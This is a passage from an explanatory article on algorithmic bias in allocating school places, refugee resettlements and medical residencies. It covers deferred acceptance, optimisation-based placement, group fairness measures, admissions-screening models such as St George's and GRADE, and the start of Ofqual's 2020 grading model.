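# Algorithmic bias in allocating school places, refugee placements and medical residencies

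## How places are allocated by algorithm, and what bias means there

An allocation system is the whole procedure, human and automated, that assigns people to a limited number of places. School districts use such systems to admit children to public schools, resettlement agencies use them to decide which town a refugee family will live in, and American teaching hospitals take part in one to recruit newly qualified doctors. In many systems, a computer only sorts ranked lists that people have drawn up. In others, a statistical model first predicts how each person would fare at each place, and a second program uses those predictions to assign people. Algorithmic bias here means that the procedure creates or passes on a systematic disadvantage for members of a group, such as an ethnic minority, pupils from poor families or refugees from a particular country. The bias can come from the scores that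 people receive or from the rule that turns scores into places, so correcting the scores may not remove it.

### Who ranks whom, and what is scarce

*Tradeoffs between Information, Tractability, and Fairness in Large Matching Markets* (Vuorinen, 2025) describes how New York City's school district, which has more than 1.1 million students, has matched students to schools since 2003. Each year roughly 80,000 students submit ranked lists for places in about 700 high school programmes. Each school must accept applicants in a priority order, set by rules that may refer to distance, siblings, test scores or a lottery. At the eight Specialized High Schools, the law requires this order to depend on a single test score. Because a city has to school every child, only seats at the schools that many families list first are scarce.

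Universities also rank applicants, but they use their own judgement and can reject a person altogether. Reform therefore works differently for universities, because their rankings are their own opinions rather than priority rules that a district can rewrite.

Refugees have much less say in where they are placed. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the American procedure at the time. The government cleared refugees for entry, nine resettlement agencies met every week or two to divide the cleared cases among themselves, and each agency then picked one of its local affiliates for each case. A case is usually a family that must stay together. Families with relatives in the country went to live near them. The agency could send all other cases, known as free cases, to any affiliate, and the procedure had no step for these refugees to rank towns.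 Case officers traditionally decided using local quotas and their own judgement (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023, *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*). Each affiliate had a yearly capacity, the number of people it could take.

Resettlement places are scarce. About 63,000 refugees were resettled worldwide in 2019, while the UN refugee agency counted over 1.4 million who needed resettlement. For those who are resettled, places in towns where work is easy to find are also scarce. In the records of HIAS, the agency that Ahani and colleagues worked with, a large share of cases had their best predicted employment at the same affiliate.

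The non-profit National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs the Match, a yearly process through which American medical graduates find hospital training posts, called residencies. Applicants apply to programmes, which interview some of them, and then both sides submit ranked lists. Both sides therefore have a say, though an applicant whom no programme interviews has very little. The NRMP (2026) reported that 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 positions in 2026. There were too few positions overall, but demand for them was uneven, and 2,862 stayed empty after the algorithm had run, including 899 in family medicine.

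### Scoring and matching

Most of these systems have two steps. In the scoring step, people receive scores, meaning any numbers that rank or rate them, such as an exam mark, an interviewer's rating or a model's prediction. In the matching step, a procedure uses the scores or rankings and the number of places available at each destination to assign people to places.

Refugee placement tools separate prediction from assignment, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes. The model's training data are records of earlier arrivals, from which it learns how employment varied with features such as country of origin, language, age, gender and education. It then predicts each new refugee's chance of employment at each feasible location. After that, an optimisation program chooses the assignment.

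The Match contains no predictive model. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes a program that works through the two sets of lists. Hospitals score applicants beforehand, when they decide whom to interview and how to rank them, and they can use software to do this. A school district that orders applicants by distance and breaks ties by lottery has no predictive model either, nor do New York's Specialized High Schools, which score applicants by exam. These systems can still be biased. An exam can understate what some pupils could do, and a distance rule favours families who can afford to live near a popular school.

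### Deferred acceptance and stability

The Match and much of school choice use a procedure called deferred acceptance. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013, a reprint of a 1962 paper) begins with the problems colleges have without it. Some applicants who receive offers will go elsewhere, so a college with *q* places has to guess how many extra offers to make. Applicants have to guess too, since telling a college that it is their third choice may hurt their chances there. The problems were worse for hospitals, where by 1950 students had less than twelve hours to answer an offer.

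Under deferred acceptance, each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. Acceptances become final only when the applications stop. For example, three applicants, Amina, Ben and Chloe, might apply to three schools with one place each.

- Amina's list is North, Park, River. Ben's is North, River, Park. Chloe's is Park, North, River.
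- North's priority order is Chloe, Ben, Amina. Park's is Amina, Chloe, Ben. River's is Amina, Ben, Chloe.

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Amina and Ben apply to North, and Chloe applies to Park. North ranks Ben higher, so it holds Ben and rejects Amina. Park holds Chloe.
2. Amina applies to Park, which ranks her above Chloe. Park holds Amina and rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to North, which ranks her above Ben. North holds Chloe and rejects Ben.
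4. Ben applies to River, which has nobody and holds him. Nobody is left without a place, so the procedure stops and every school admits the applicant it is holding.

Amina goes to Park, Chloe to North and Ben to River. Each gets a second choice.

This assignment is stable because it has no blocking pair, meaning an applicant and a school that would both gain by ignoring the official result and making their own arrangement. A blocking pair exists when an applicant prefers another school to her own and that school either has an empty place or ranks her above someone it has admitted. Ben and Amina would both prefer North, but North has admitted Chloe, whom it ranks above them. Chloe would prefer Park, but Park has admitted Amina, whom it ranks above Chloe.

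This procedure always produces a stable assignment. If an applicant prefers another school to the one she is assigned, she must have applied there earlier and lost the place to people the school ranks higher. The school replaces the people it holds only with people it ranks higher, so it ranks everyone it finally admits above her. Gale and Shapley used this argument to prove that a stable assignment always exists.

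They also proved that, when applicants do the proposing, every applicant does at least as well as in any other stable assignment. A school is possible for an applicant if some stable assignment sends her there. Suppose that no applicant has yet been rejected by a possible school, and a full school now rejects Amina in favour of applicants it ranks higher. Each of those applicants prefers this school to any other that is still possible for them. If Amina took a place there anyway, one of them would have to go somewhere worse, and that person and the school would form a blocking pair. So the school was never possible for Amina, and the same argument applies to each later rejection.

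Which side proposes can matter a good deal. One of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three participants on each side, has three stable assignments. The first gives everyone on one side their first choice and everyone on the other side their last, the second reverses this, and the third gives everybody their second choice. In the Match, applicants propose. The NRMP adopted this version in 1998 after a debate about whether the older one favoured hospitals, although the study behind the change found that it would alter very few placements. A stable assignment may not exist when couples submit joint lists, as 1,258 couples did in 2026 (NRMP, *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers*, 2026), but in practice the program has found one.

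Applicants also can't get a better place by listing schools in a false order, as long as they can list as many schools as they like. But stability can leave pupils with worse places than they could otherwise have. In the small example, if Amina and Chloe swapped places, both would have their first choice and Ben would still be at River. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because Ben and North would then form a blocking pair, even though respecting Ben's priority at North doesn't get him a better place.

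Whether that sacrifice is worth making depends on how good the school's priority order is. Stability protects an applicant from losing a place to someone lower in that order, but not from the order itself being wrong.

### Total-benefit assignment

Refugee placement tools use a different matching rule. In place of two sets of ranked lists they take a single table of predictions. Let *w*(*i*,*j*) be the predicted outcome of person *i* at place *j*, for instance the chance of finding a job there, and let *s*(*j*) be the capacity of place *j*. Let *x*(*i*,*j*) equal 1 if person *i* goes to place *j* and 0 otherwise. A total-benefit assignment solves this problem:

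maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*(*i*,*j*) · *x*(*i*,*j*)

subject to Σⱼ *x*(*i*,*j*) = 1 for every person *i*, and Σᵢ *x*(*i*,*j*) ≤ *s*(*j*) for every place *j*.

The two conditions mean that everyone goes to exactly one place and that no place exceeds its capacity. Ahani and colleagues adapt the problem to families. Their *w*(*i*,*j*) is the expected number of family members who will find work, and each family member takes up one unit of capacity. If an affiliate cannot serve a family, for example because it has no translator for the family's language, the researchers set *w*(*i*,*j*) to minus infinity so that the program never chooses that match.

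The formula does not include anyone's preferences. *Migration as Submodular Optimization* (2018) contrasts this approach with proposals that ask refugees to rank localities and then match on the answers. It also spells out an assumption behind the sum, that a refugee's chance of getting a job depends on the refugee and the locality but not on who else goes there. This may not hold if, for example, twenty welders are sent to a small town, where they could compete for the same jobs.

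A total also does not account for who receives the benefit. Freund and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with room for 50 each. Members of group A have a 0.9 chance of work in Location 1 and 0.7 in Location 2. For group B the chances are 0.2 and 0.1, so both groups do better in Location 1. Sending all of A to Location 1 and all of B to Location 2 gives 45 + 5 = 50 expected jobs, while the reverse gives 35 + 10 = 45. The program therefore sends every member of B to the worse location.

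If a lottery gave each group half the places in each location, A would expect 40 jobs and B 7.5, or 47.5 in all. The optimal assignment raises the total to 50 by giving A five more jobs and B 2.5 fewer, so B loses a third of its expected employment.

### What counts as bias

People use the word for at least four distinct faults.

A test score may understate what a group of students can do. Vuorinen, working with Yuri Faenza, Swati Gupta and Xuan Zhang, compared the Specialized High Schools test marks of students whom the city classes as disadvantaged with those of everyone else. The two distributions nearly coincide if the disadvantaged students' marks are divided by 0.88, or if 49 points are added to them. Their model assumes that both groups have the same distribution of potential, and that a disadvantaged student with potential *Z* scores only 0.88*Z*. They observed the gap in marks, but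 equal potential is an assumption, which is reasonable but cannot be confirmed from the marks alone. A test can also measure a student's present preparation correctly and still understate what she would achieve with the tutoring that others had. Whether to call such a test biased depends on whether the school means to reward preparation or potential.

An understated score can also change where people with correct scores are placed. In the three-school example, suppose North's order came from a test that wrongly put Amina below Ben. With the correct order (Chloe, Amina, Ben), North would have held Amina in the first round, Ben would have gone to River, and the procedure would have stopped there, with Amina at North and Chloe at Park. Because of the error, both Amina and Chloe missed their first choices, while Ben ended up at River either way.

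A model can also make more errors for one group without scoring it systematically too high or too low. The usual cause is too little data on that group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes two requirements that people often confuse: that the training data mirror the population, and that they include enough cases from each group for equally reliable predictions. If a nationality makes up 2 per cent of arrivals, a perfectly representative file of 5,000 records has 100 for that nationality, spread over dozens of towns. Predictions for the group will be poor, some too high and some too low, so many of its members may go to the wrong place even if its average score is correct.

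Bias can also come from the choice of target, the outcome that a model learns to predict. American agencies have to report whether refugees are in work 90 days after arrival, and *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) calls this the key and only outcome that they must report. Employment at 90 days is the natural target because the data exist, but it is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another, here how well a family settles. Resettlement is meant mainly for the most vulnerable, including survivors of torture and people in urgent need of medical care, and a job within three months is an odd measure of how well they have settled. A model could predict the 90-day figure perfectly and still serve them badly. The encyclopedia's example comes from criminal justice, where arrests stand in for crimes. Because arrests also reflect where the police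 patrol, they track crimes less accurately for some groups than for others.

Finally, a rule can have a much worse effect on one group even though it never mentions the group and contains no error. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In the two-location example, Freund and colleagues assume perfectly accurate predictions, and group B still gets the worse town every time, so more or better data would change nothing. Some would say that this is not bias, since no number is false, and they are correct as a matter of statistics. The encyclopedia reports an opposing moral argument from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. She argues that if past injustice produced the difference that the accurate data record, acting on the data prolongs the injustice, which is a reason against doing so, though other reasons can outweigh it.

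These faults can occur together but require different remedies. A correction factor may repair an understated score. Thin data require more records, and a poor target must be replaced. Where disparate impact occurs without error, only the matching rule or the capacities are left to change.

### Measuring fairness between groups

Researchers look for these faults by comparing figures across groups. A group fairness measure is a requirement for how those figures should compare. The simplest requires equal selection rates, so that the same share of each group gets a place. Another requires equal error rates. The false negative rate is the share turned down among people who would have succeeded, and the false positive rate is the share selected among people who would not have. A third measure, predictive parity, requires that selected people be equally likely to succeed whichever group they come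 from.

These generally cannot all hold at once when the groups' base rates, meaning the shares who would in fact succeed, differ. The table gives an invented case in which the error rates are equal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would succeed (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| Selected, would succeed | 40 | 16 |
| Selected, would not succeed | 10 | 16 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
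| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of selected who would succeed | 80% | 50% |

The selection rates are 18 percentage points apart because the groups' base rates differ. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *n* the false negative rate and *p* the false positive rate. The selection rate is then *b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*. If *n* and *p* are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (1 − *n* − *p*), which here is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if 1 − *n* equals *p*. In the second case, the system is no better than a lottery, because people who would succeed are no more likely to be selected than people who would not.

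If selection rates must be equal, each group gets 41 of the 82 places. Group A has 50 people who would succeed, so at least 9 of them miss out, a false negative rate of at least 18 per cent. Group B has only 20 people who would succeed, so at least 21 of its places go to people who would not, a false positive rate of at least 26 per cent. A perfect predictor could reduce A's false positives and B's false negatives to zero, but the error rates would still be unequal.

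The bottom row of the table shows a separate conflict, which became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. Yet a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Computer scientists soon proved that predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ, unless the tool makes no mistakes. Even a perfect tool would not equalise selection rates. With places to spare, it would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

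Which measure should take priority depends partly on where the base rates come from. If B's 20 per cent comes from a test that underestimates B, the case for equal selection rates is strong. If the figure is accurate, equal selection rates mean choosing some people who are likely to fail, which may harm both them and the people they displace. Those who run an allocation system seldom know the true base rates, because they can't observe how rejected applicants would have done.

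Refugee placement needs a different measure because every case is placed somewhere, so there are no selection rates to compare. Freund and colleagues set a minimum average outcome for each group and let the policy maker choose the rule that determines it. In their two-location example, setting each group's minimum at its average under random assignment gives group B a minimum of 0.15. Maximizing the worst-off group's average instead places all of B in Location 1, which gives B an average of 0.20 and results in five fewer expected jobs overall than the unconstrained optimum. Given the probabilities in the example, no assignment could bring B's average close to A's.

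### Whether the comparison is worth making

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that comparisons between groups draw attention away from larger questions. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would be just as troubling. Similarly, vendors of hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance at all.

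Researchers who study algorithms tend to take the number of places as given and ask who should get them. "But nothing is truly fixed," Narayanan writes. Building a model costs money, and under certain conditions an agency would do more good by spending it on extra places and accepting a cruder way of choosing applicants. In this field, too, someone decides every capacity. In the United States, the president sets the yearly ceiling on refugees. A city can open another selective school or stop having them. A fairness measure that takes the capacity *s*(*j*) as an input can't show whether that capacity is defensible.

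Even if all of that is true, the measurements are still worth having, because a gap is evidence of unfairness, though equality proves little. Narayanan accepts much of this, holding that fairness metrics can alert people to a discriminatory system but should never be treated as constraints to satisfy for their own sake. The essay also lists cases, though only a few, in which a measured disparity led to a change. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased by gender, and a British police force altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Hellman similarly treats unequal error rates as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself.

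In the 2026 Match, 54.4 per cent of foreign-born graduates of medical schools outside the United States who needed a visa matched to a first-year post, compared with 67.9 per cent of those who did not need one, according to NRMP. The matching algorithm uses only the ranked lists, so the gap must have arisen earlier, in how residency programmes chose and ranked applicants or in who applied where. These percentages alone cannot show whether the gap comes from hospitals' reluctance to sponsor visas, differences between the applicants, or both.

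## Models that learn from past selectors

A residency programme that wants software to sort its applications can train it on years of past applications, each marked with whether the programme invited the applicant to interview. Medical schools and graduate departments have similar records. Several teams have trained models on such records, using the past decision as the target. These models predict what the past selectors would have decided about a new applicant, and the predictions can be accurate even if those selectors chose unfairly.

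### How a prejudice becomes a weight

The developers first turn each old application into a row of numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. These may be exam marks, hours of research, or a 1 or 0 for having attended a particular college. They add a label, which is 1 if the selectors invited the applicant and 0 if they did not. A common type of model, logistic regression, then estimates the chance of an invitation as

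*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

The developers train the model by finding the weights *w* that bring the predicted chances as close as possible to the labels. They then run it on files they kept out of training and count how often its predictions match the selectors' decisions.

If a panel invited 50 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B, although everyone had the same marks, then marks can't explain the gap, and the model fits the decisions better only if it gives group membership a weight. Since *z* is the logarithm of the odds of an invitation, it should be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for A and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for B, so training gives membership of group B a weight of −0.85. If each extra exam mark adds 0.1 to *z*, a member of B needs eight or nine more marks than a member of A to get the same score.

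Training treats this weight the same way as the weight on marks, because both reduce the error. If a developer noticed this weight and set it to zero, the model would fit the records less well.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen did much the same thing by hand in the 1970s. He was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and helped screen its applications, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. The assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so the paper stage decided most outcomes. Franglen wanted to save time and make the grading more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to imitate them, and adjusted it until its results were close to theirs.

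In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports a 90–95 per cent correlation between the two sets of grades. IEEE Spectrum reports instead that the program and the assessors agreed in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. This is a different measure and less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every applicant would have agreed with the assessors about 75 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

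The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average. As many as 60 of roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. At the school's usual rate, 60 interviews would have led to about 42 offers, though these applicants may have been borderline candidates with a below-average chance of an offer.

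Some staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. They reviewed the program and noticed that it took account of names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect. Because the rules came from that data, they reproduced the bias in earlier admissions decisions.

Two senior lecturers at the school, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, had meanwhile noticed how few students at London medical schools were from ethnic minorities. Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* describes how they went through names and photographs from other schools and published their findings in 1986. That December they reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act.

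The commission reported in 1988 that St George's had discriminated by race and by sex. It could have served the school with a formal notice but chose not to. The school tried to trace people it might have wronged, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the commission's main criticism of the staff was that many had no idea what the program contained and that those who did know failed to report the bias. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that no one have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national form to include a question about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they admitted with those who had applied.

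St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. In Burke and Collier's count, 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, although the Royal Free had 16 per cent. These figures don't show that the program was fair, because nobody knew what share of each school's applicants had such names. If it was 20 per cent at St George's and 5 per cent at Westminster, then St George's was admitting far too few and Westminster about the right number. Besides, the students counted took their final examinations between 1982 and 1984. A British medical degree takes at least five years, so they had entered by 1979, when people still did the screening.

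Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison more worrying than reassuring because of what it implied about the other schools. Later evidence supports their concern. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (1995) reported that minority applicants did significantly worse at 12 of 28 British medical schools and received fewer offers than other applicants with the same estimated grades. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names on the forms. The disadvantage had shrunk since 1986. St George's was unusual mainly because it had written its discrimination into explicit rules, which the commission could read.

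### Three later models

Computers now do the fitting that Franglen did by hand. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe GRADE, a model that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used to help screen doctoral applicants. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 to predict whether the committee would admit or reject an applicant. GRADE is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which reduces the less useful ones to zero. Of 427 inputs, 58 kept a nonzero weight. Undergraduate grades and the department's past rate of admitting people from the applicant's last institution were among the most predictive.

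In 2013 GRADE scored 588 new applications. Reviewers had to read only the 148 in the middle range in full. They quickly checked the 27 highest and 413 lowest, and fully reviewed any whose score they disagreed with. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut reviewing time by 74 per cent.

GRADE's predictions matched the committee's decisions in 87.1 per cent of cases, but rejecting everyone would have scored 84.4 per cent. The model was much better at finding weak applications, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections. However, reviewers could see its score while they worked, so their decisions were not an independent test of it. Steve Rolston, who chaired the University of Maryland's physics department, told Inside Higher Ed in 2020 that being told an algorithm had rejected someone would "inevitably bias the way you look at it". Any later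 decisions added to the training data would also carry that influence.

To check for bias, Waters and Miikkulainen gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model gave all three zero weight, and they concluded that the department decided on academic merit. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan was surprised that nobody appeared to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups. Without that comparison, it isn't possible to tell whether the critics or the developers are right.

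The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but announced this only in December, on Twitter, while the two developers were giving a talk about the system. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), the department cited the potential to encode bias in its tweet, and a university spokesperson later said the software had become hard to maintain.

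*Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* (Keir, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, built at Northwell Health in New York, that predicts whether a medical school would invite an applicant to interview. The school receives more than 5,000 applications a year for about 100 places, and five years of applications provided 22,258 usable files. The model combines many decision trees, so it has no single weight for each input. On 4,452 files kept aside for testing, it agreed with the school's decisions 88 per cent of the time. The school had invited 63 per cent of the applicants the model selected, and the model selected 74 per cent of those the school had invited. These figures imply that the school invited about 17 per cent of the test group, so predicting rejection for everyone would have been right about 83 per cent of the time.

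The researchers also simulated a year's admissions with 6,092 applicants, in which the model passed 1,689 uncertain cases to people. The combined process was 96 per cent accurate. That figure overstates the model's performance, because people handled the hardest cases and accuracy was measured against human decisions.

Keir and colleagues included race among the model's 20 inputs because the school wanted a diverse intake, and being Latino raised an applicant's score. The model rejected Latino and African American applicants at lower rates than applicants overall, but it was somewhat less likely to invite African Americans. Native Americans did worse on both measures. There were only 36 of them, too few for reliable predictions, and the researchers recommend that a person read every Native American application. They note that these comparisons don't account for applicants' qualifications.

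At New York University, Burk-Rafel, Reinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine-Learning-Based Decision Support Tool*, used data on 8,243 applicants to a large internal medicine residency from 2018 to 2020. Their model also predicted interview invitations. A review of the field, *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (Verghese, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), lists the model's sensitivity as 91 per cent, meaning that it found 91 per cent of the applicants whom reviewers had invited. The review also lists an area under the curve of 0.95, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen invited applicant higher than a randomly chosen applicant who was not invited.

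The tool also picked out 20 candidates whom human screening had missed. Gottlieb-Smith, Xixis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Residency Recruitment*, attribute such misses to the large number of applications and to overreliance on a single factor. A model trained to copy reviewers can catch their oversights because it follows the pattern of their decisions over three years, while a tired reader or a crude exam cut-off departs from it. The 20 resembled the people the programme normally invited. If reviewers had consistently underrated some group, the model would have given its members low scores too, and they would not have been among the 20. Gottlieb-Smith and colleagues also report that the tool was in line with the programme's stated screening factors. This is evidence that the tool copied the reviewers faithfully, but doesn't show how different groups fared.

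Newer models use text written by applicants and their referees. In *Advancing Holistic Review During Residency Application*, a follow-up from New York University, Mahtani, Reinstein and colleagues predict invitations from applicants' descriptions of their experiences. *The Role of Natural Language Processing in Graduate Medical Education* (2025) covers other models that use recommendation letters to predict invitations or success in the Match. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Tool for Plastic Surgery Residency*, by Zhu, Bachina and Heron at Johns Hopkins (2026), extended screening models to another specialty.

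### Is a consistent model fairer?

Keir and colleagues argue that a model, unlike a person, at least gives the same answer whenever it receives the same application. At their school, about half of the applicants whose evaluators' scores totalled between 30 and 40 got an interview. The defence is sound on this point, because nobody's chances should depend on who happens to open the file.

A model that scores applicants consistently removes the differences between selectors but keeps whatever they have in common. If one reviewer in four takes 20 points off members of group B and the others take off nothing, a model trained on all their decisions will learn something close to the average, a 5-point deduction for every member of B. When applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off, B loses as many places as before. The model rejects every member of B within 5 points above the cut-off, whereas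 the reviewers rejected a quarter of those within 20 points above it. Some stronger candidates therefore gain places at the expense of weaker ones, who can no longer get in by being assigned a reviewer who makes no deduction. Keir and colleagues themselves warn that reducing variability may make systemic bias worse.

A model that applies the same standard to every applicant also applies any favouritism in that standard consistently. One of the most important inputs in the Northwell model was a strong connection to the institution, such as a relative who worked there. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that a uniform standard stops irrelevant characteristics from giving anyone an advantage.

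A fixed rule can also go out of date. Gottlieb-Smith and colleagues give the example of a new section of the residency application in which candidates describe hardships they have overcome. A model trained on earlier applications would ignore the section, even at a programme that values resilience.

The better argument for consistency is that a fixed rule is easier to examine than a committee. Keir and colleagues suggest that their model may be most useful for showing a school what it actually rewards, which could differ from its stated priorities. A school could use a model this way without letting it screen applicants.

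### Does deleting race and sex help?

Deleting an attribute prevents a model from weighting it directly, but any other input that differs between groups can act as a proxy. The St George's program had no field for race, yet it discriminated by race using surname and birthplace.

The panel described earlier, which invited 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, can show how much of a prejudice survives when group membership is removed from the data. Each group has 100 applicants with identical marks. Most of A went to College X and most of B to College Y, but the panel ignored colleges. A developer now deletes group membership and trains a model to predict the panel's invitations from college alone.

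| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from College X | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants from College Y | 20 | 80 |
| Invited by the panel | 50 | 30 |
| Average chance predicted by the model | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Invited if the model fills the same 80 places | 64 | 16 |

The panel invited 46 of the 100 applicants from College X (40 from group A and 6 from group B) and 34 per cent of those from College Y. The model learns these rates and so gives applicants from College X higher predictions, though the college played no part in the panel's decisions. Deletion has cut the gap between the groups' average predictions from 20 percentage points to 7.2, a fall of almost two-thirds.

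The invitations become more unequal. The model ranks everyone from College X above everyone from College Y, so a lottery among the College X applicants fills all 80 places, on average with 64 people from group A and 16 from group B. The prejudiced panel invited 30 from group B, about twice as many. Because of a small difference in scores, no one from College Y is invited, including its 20 applicants from group A.

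GRADE used the past admission rate of each applicant's institution as an input. Waters and Miikkulainen counted 714 institutions in four years of data, and many of them had sent only a few applicants. For those institutions, the model adjusted the rate towards the average for other rarely seen institutions. It also used a rating of each institution as elite, good or other, based on a survey of the department's faculty. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that such a system might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities.

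The developers' finding of zero weights addresses only part of this criticism. If the Texas committee had behaved like the panel in the example, adding group membership back into the model would have revealed the bias, because group explains the panel's decisions better than college does. The zero weights are therefore reasonable evidence against a flat deduction like the one at St George's. But a committee might instead have underrated all applicants from historically Black universities, whatever their ethnicity. With the university already in the model, the applicant's ethnicity would not improve its predictions and would get zero weight, but Black applicants would still lose places. The penalty on weights can also reduce the weight for a small but real effect to zero, especially for a group with few applicants.

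Deletion is harder when models process free text. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, trained on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men, marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Evidence on recommendation letters is mixed. Gottlieb-Smith and colleagues cite a study of general surgery letters that found gender bias even among applicants with similar clerkship grades. But Verghese and colleagues include a study of 2,094 letters for paediatric residencies in which the balance between words about achievement and words about relationships did not differ significantly by the applicant's gender or race. A developer would need to check the letters in each specialty.

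Removing race from a model can also have drawbacks. In the Northwell model, it would have removed an input that raised some minority applicants' scores. And a school that never records race can't tell whether its model disadvantages any racial group, which is why the commission wanted a question about race added to the British form.

### Using later success as the target

A school could make its model less dependent on selectors' past decisions by training it on how students turned out. Keir and colleagues considered using honours, licensing-exam scores and residency placements, but saw several problems. Only 99 students enter their school each year, so five years would supply about 500 records instead of 22,258. Honours and competitive specialties are also doubtful measures of a good doctor, and a school that selected for them might produce fewer primary care doctors. The model would also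 still depend partly on past decisions, because a school has no results for the applicants it turned away.

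## Grades predicted from a school's past results: England in 2020

GRADE used the record of an applicant's last institution as one input among many. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, let a school's past results determine how many of its pupils could get each A-level grade. A-levels are exams that pupils take at 18, usually in three subjects. Universities make most offers on condition that applicants reach particular grades, so a pupil can lose a place because of one lower grade.

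The government cancelled the exams in March because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years as far as possible, according to the website Economics Observatory. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator did this for 718,276 A-level entries.

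For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of all the pupils. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades. In earlier research, teachers' estimates had correlated well with exam results (0.76 to 0.85), but about a third were too high and only a sixth too low. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. If the teachers' grades had stood, the share of A*s, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent in 2020.

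Schools also differed in how generously they graded pupils. Without some correction, a pupil with cautious teachers would have lost out to an equally good pupil with optimistic ones. This was Ofqual's best argument for standardising grades. Some residency software adjusts medical schools' grades for a similar reason.

### How the model set the grades

The model treated each subject at each school separately. For every grade, it calculated the share of this year's pupils who could get that grade or better:

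*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

- *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
- *p* is the share of those earlier pupils whom the model would have predicted to do so from their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16.
- *q* is the same prediction for the pupils of 2020.
- *r* is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, taken from the earlier years or from 2020, whichever is lower.

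To calculate *p* and *q*, Ofqual divided A-level students nationally into ten equal bands by their average GCSE result and calculated the share of each band that got each A-level grade. In its example table, 78.6 per cent of the top band got an A or better, compared with 44.8 per cent of the second band and 6.7 per cent of the fifth. A school's prediction is the average of these shares over its pupils. Because the formula uses only the difference between *q* and *p*, a school whose pupils usually did worse than their GCSEs predicted kept that shortfall in 2020.

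In a hypothetical school, 10 per cent of past pupils got an A or better. GCSE results predict 20 per cent for this year's class and 15 per cent for earlier classes, and every pupil has a GCSE record, so *r* is 1. The model allows 10 + (20 − 15) = 15 per cent. In a class of 20 that is three pupils, so the three whom the teachers ranked highest get an A or A*, and the fourth gets a B at most. The fourth pupil's work affects that grade only through the ranking. Even if the teachers think four pupils are equally good and give them all an A, they have to rank one of them fourth.

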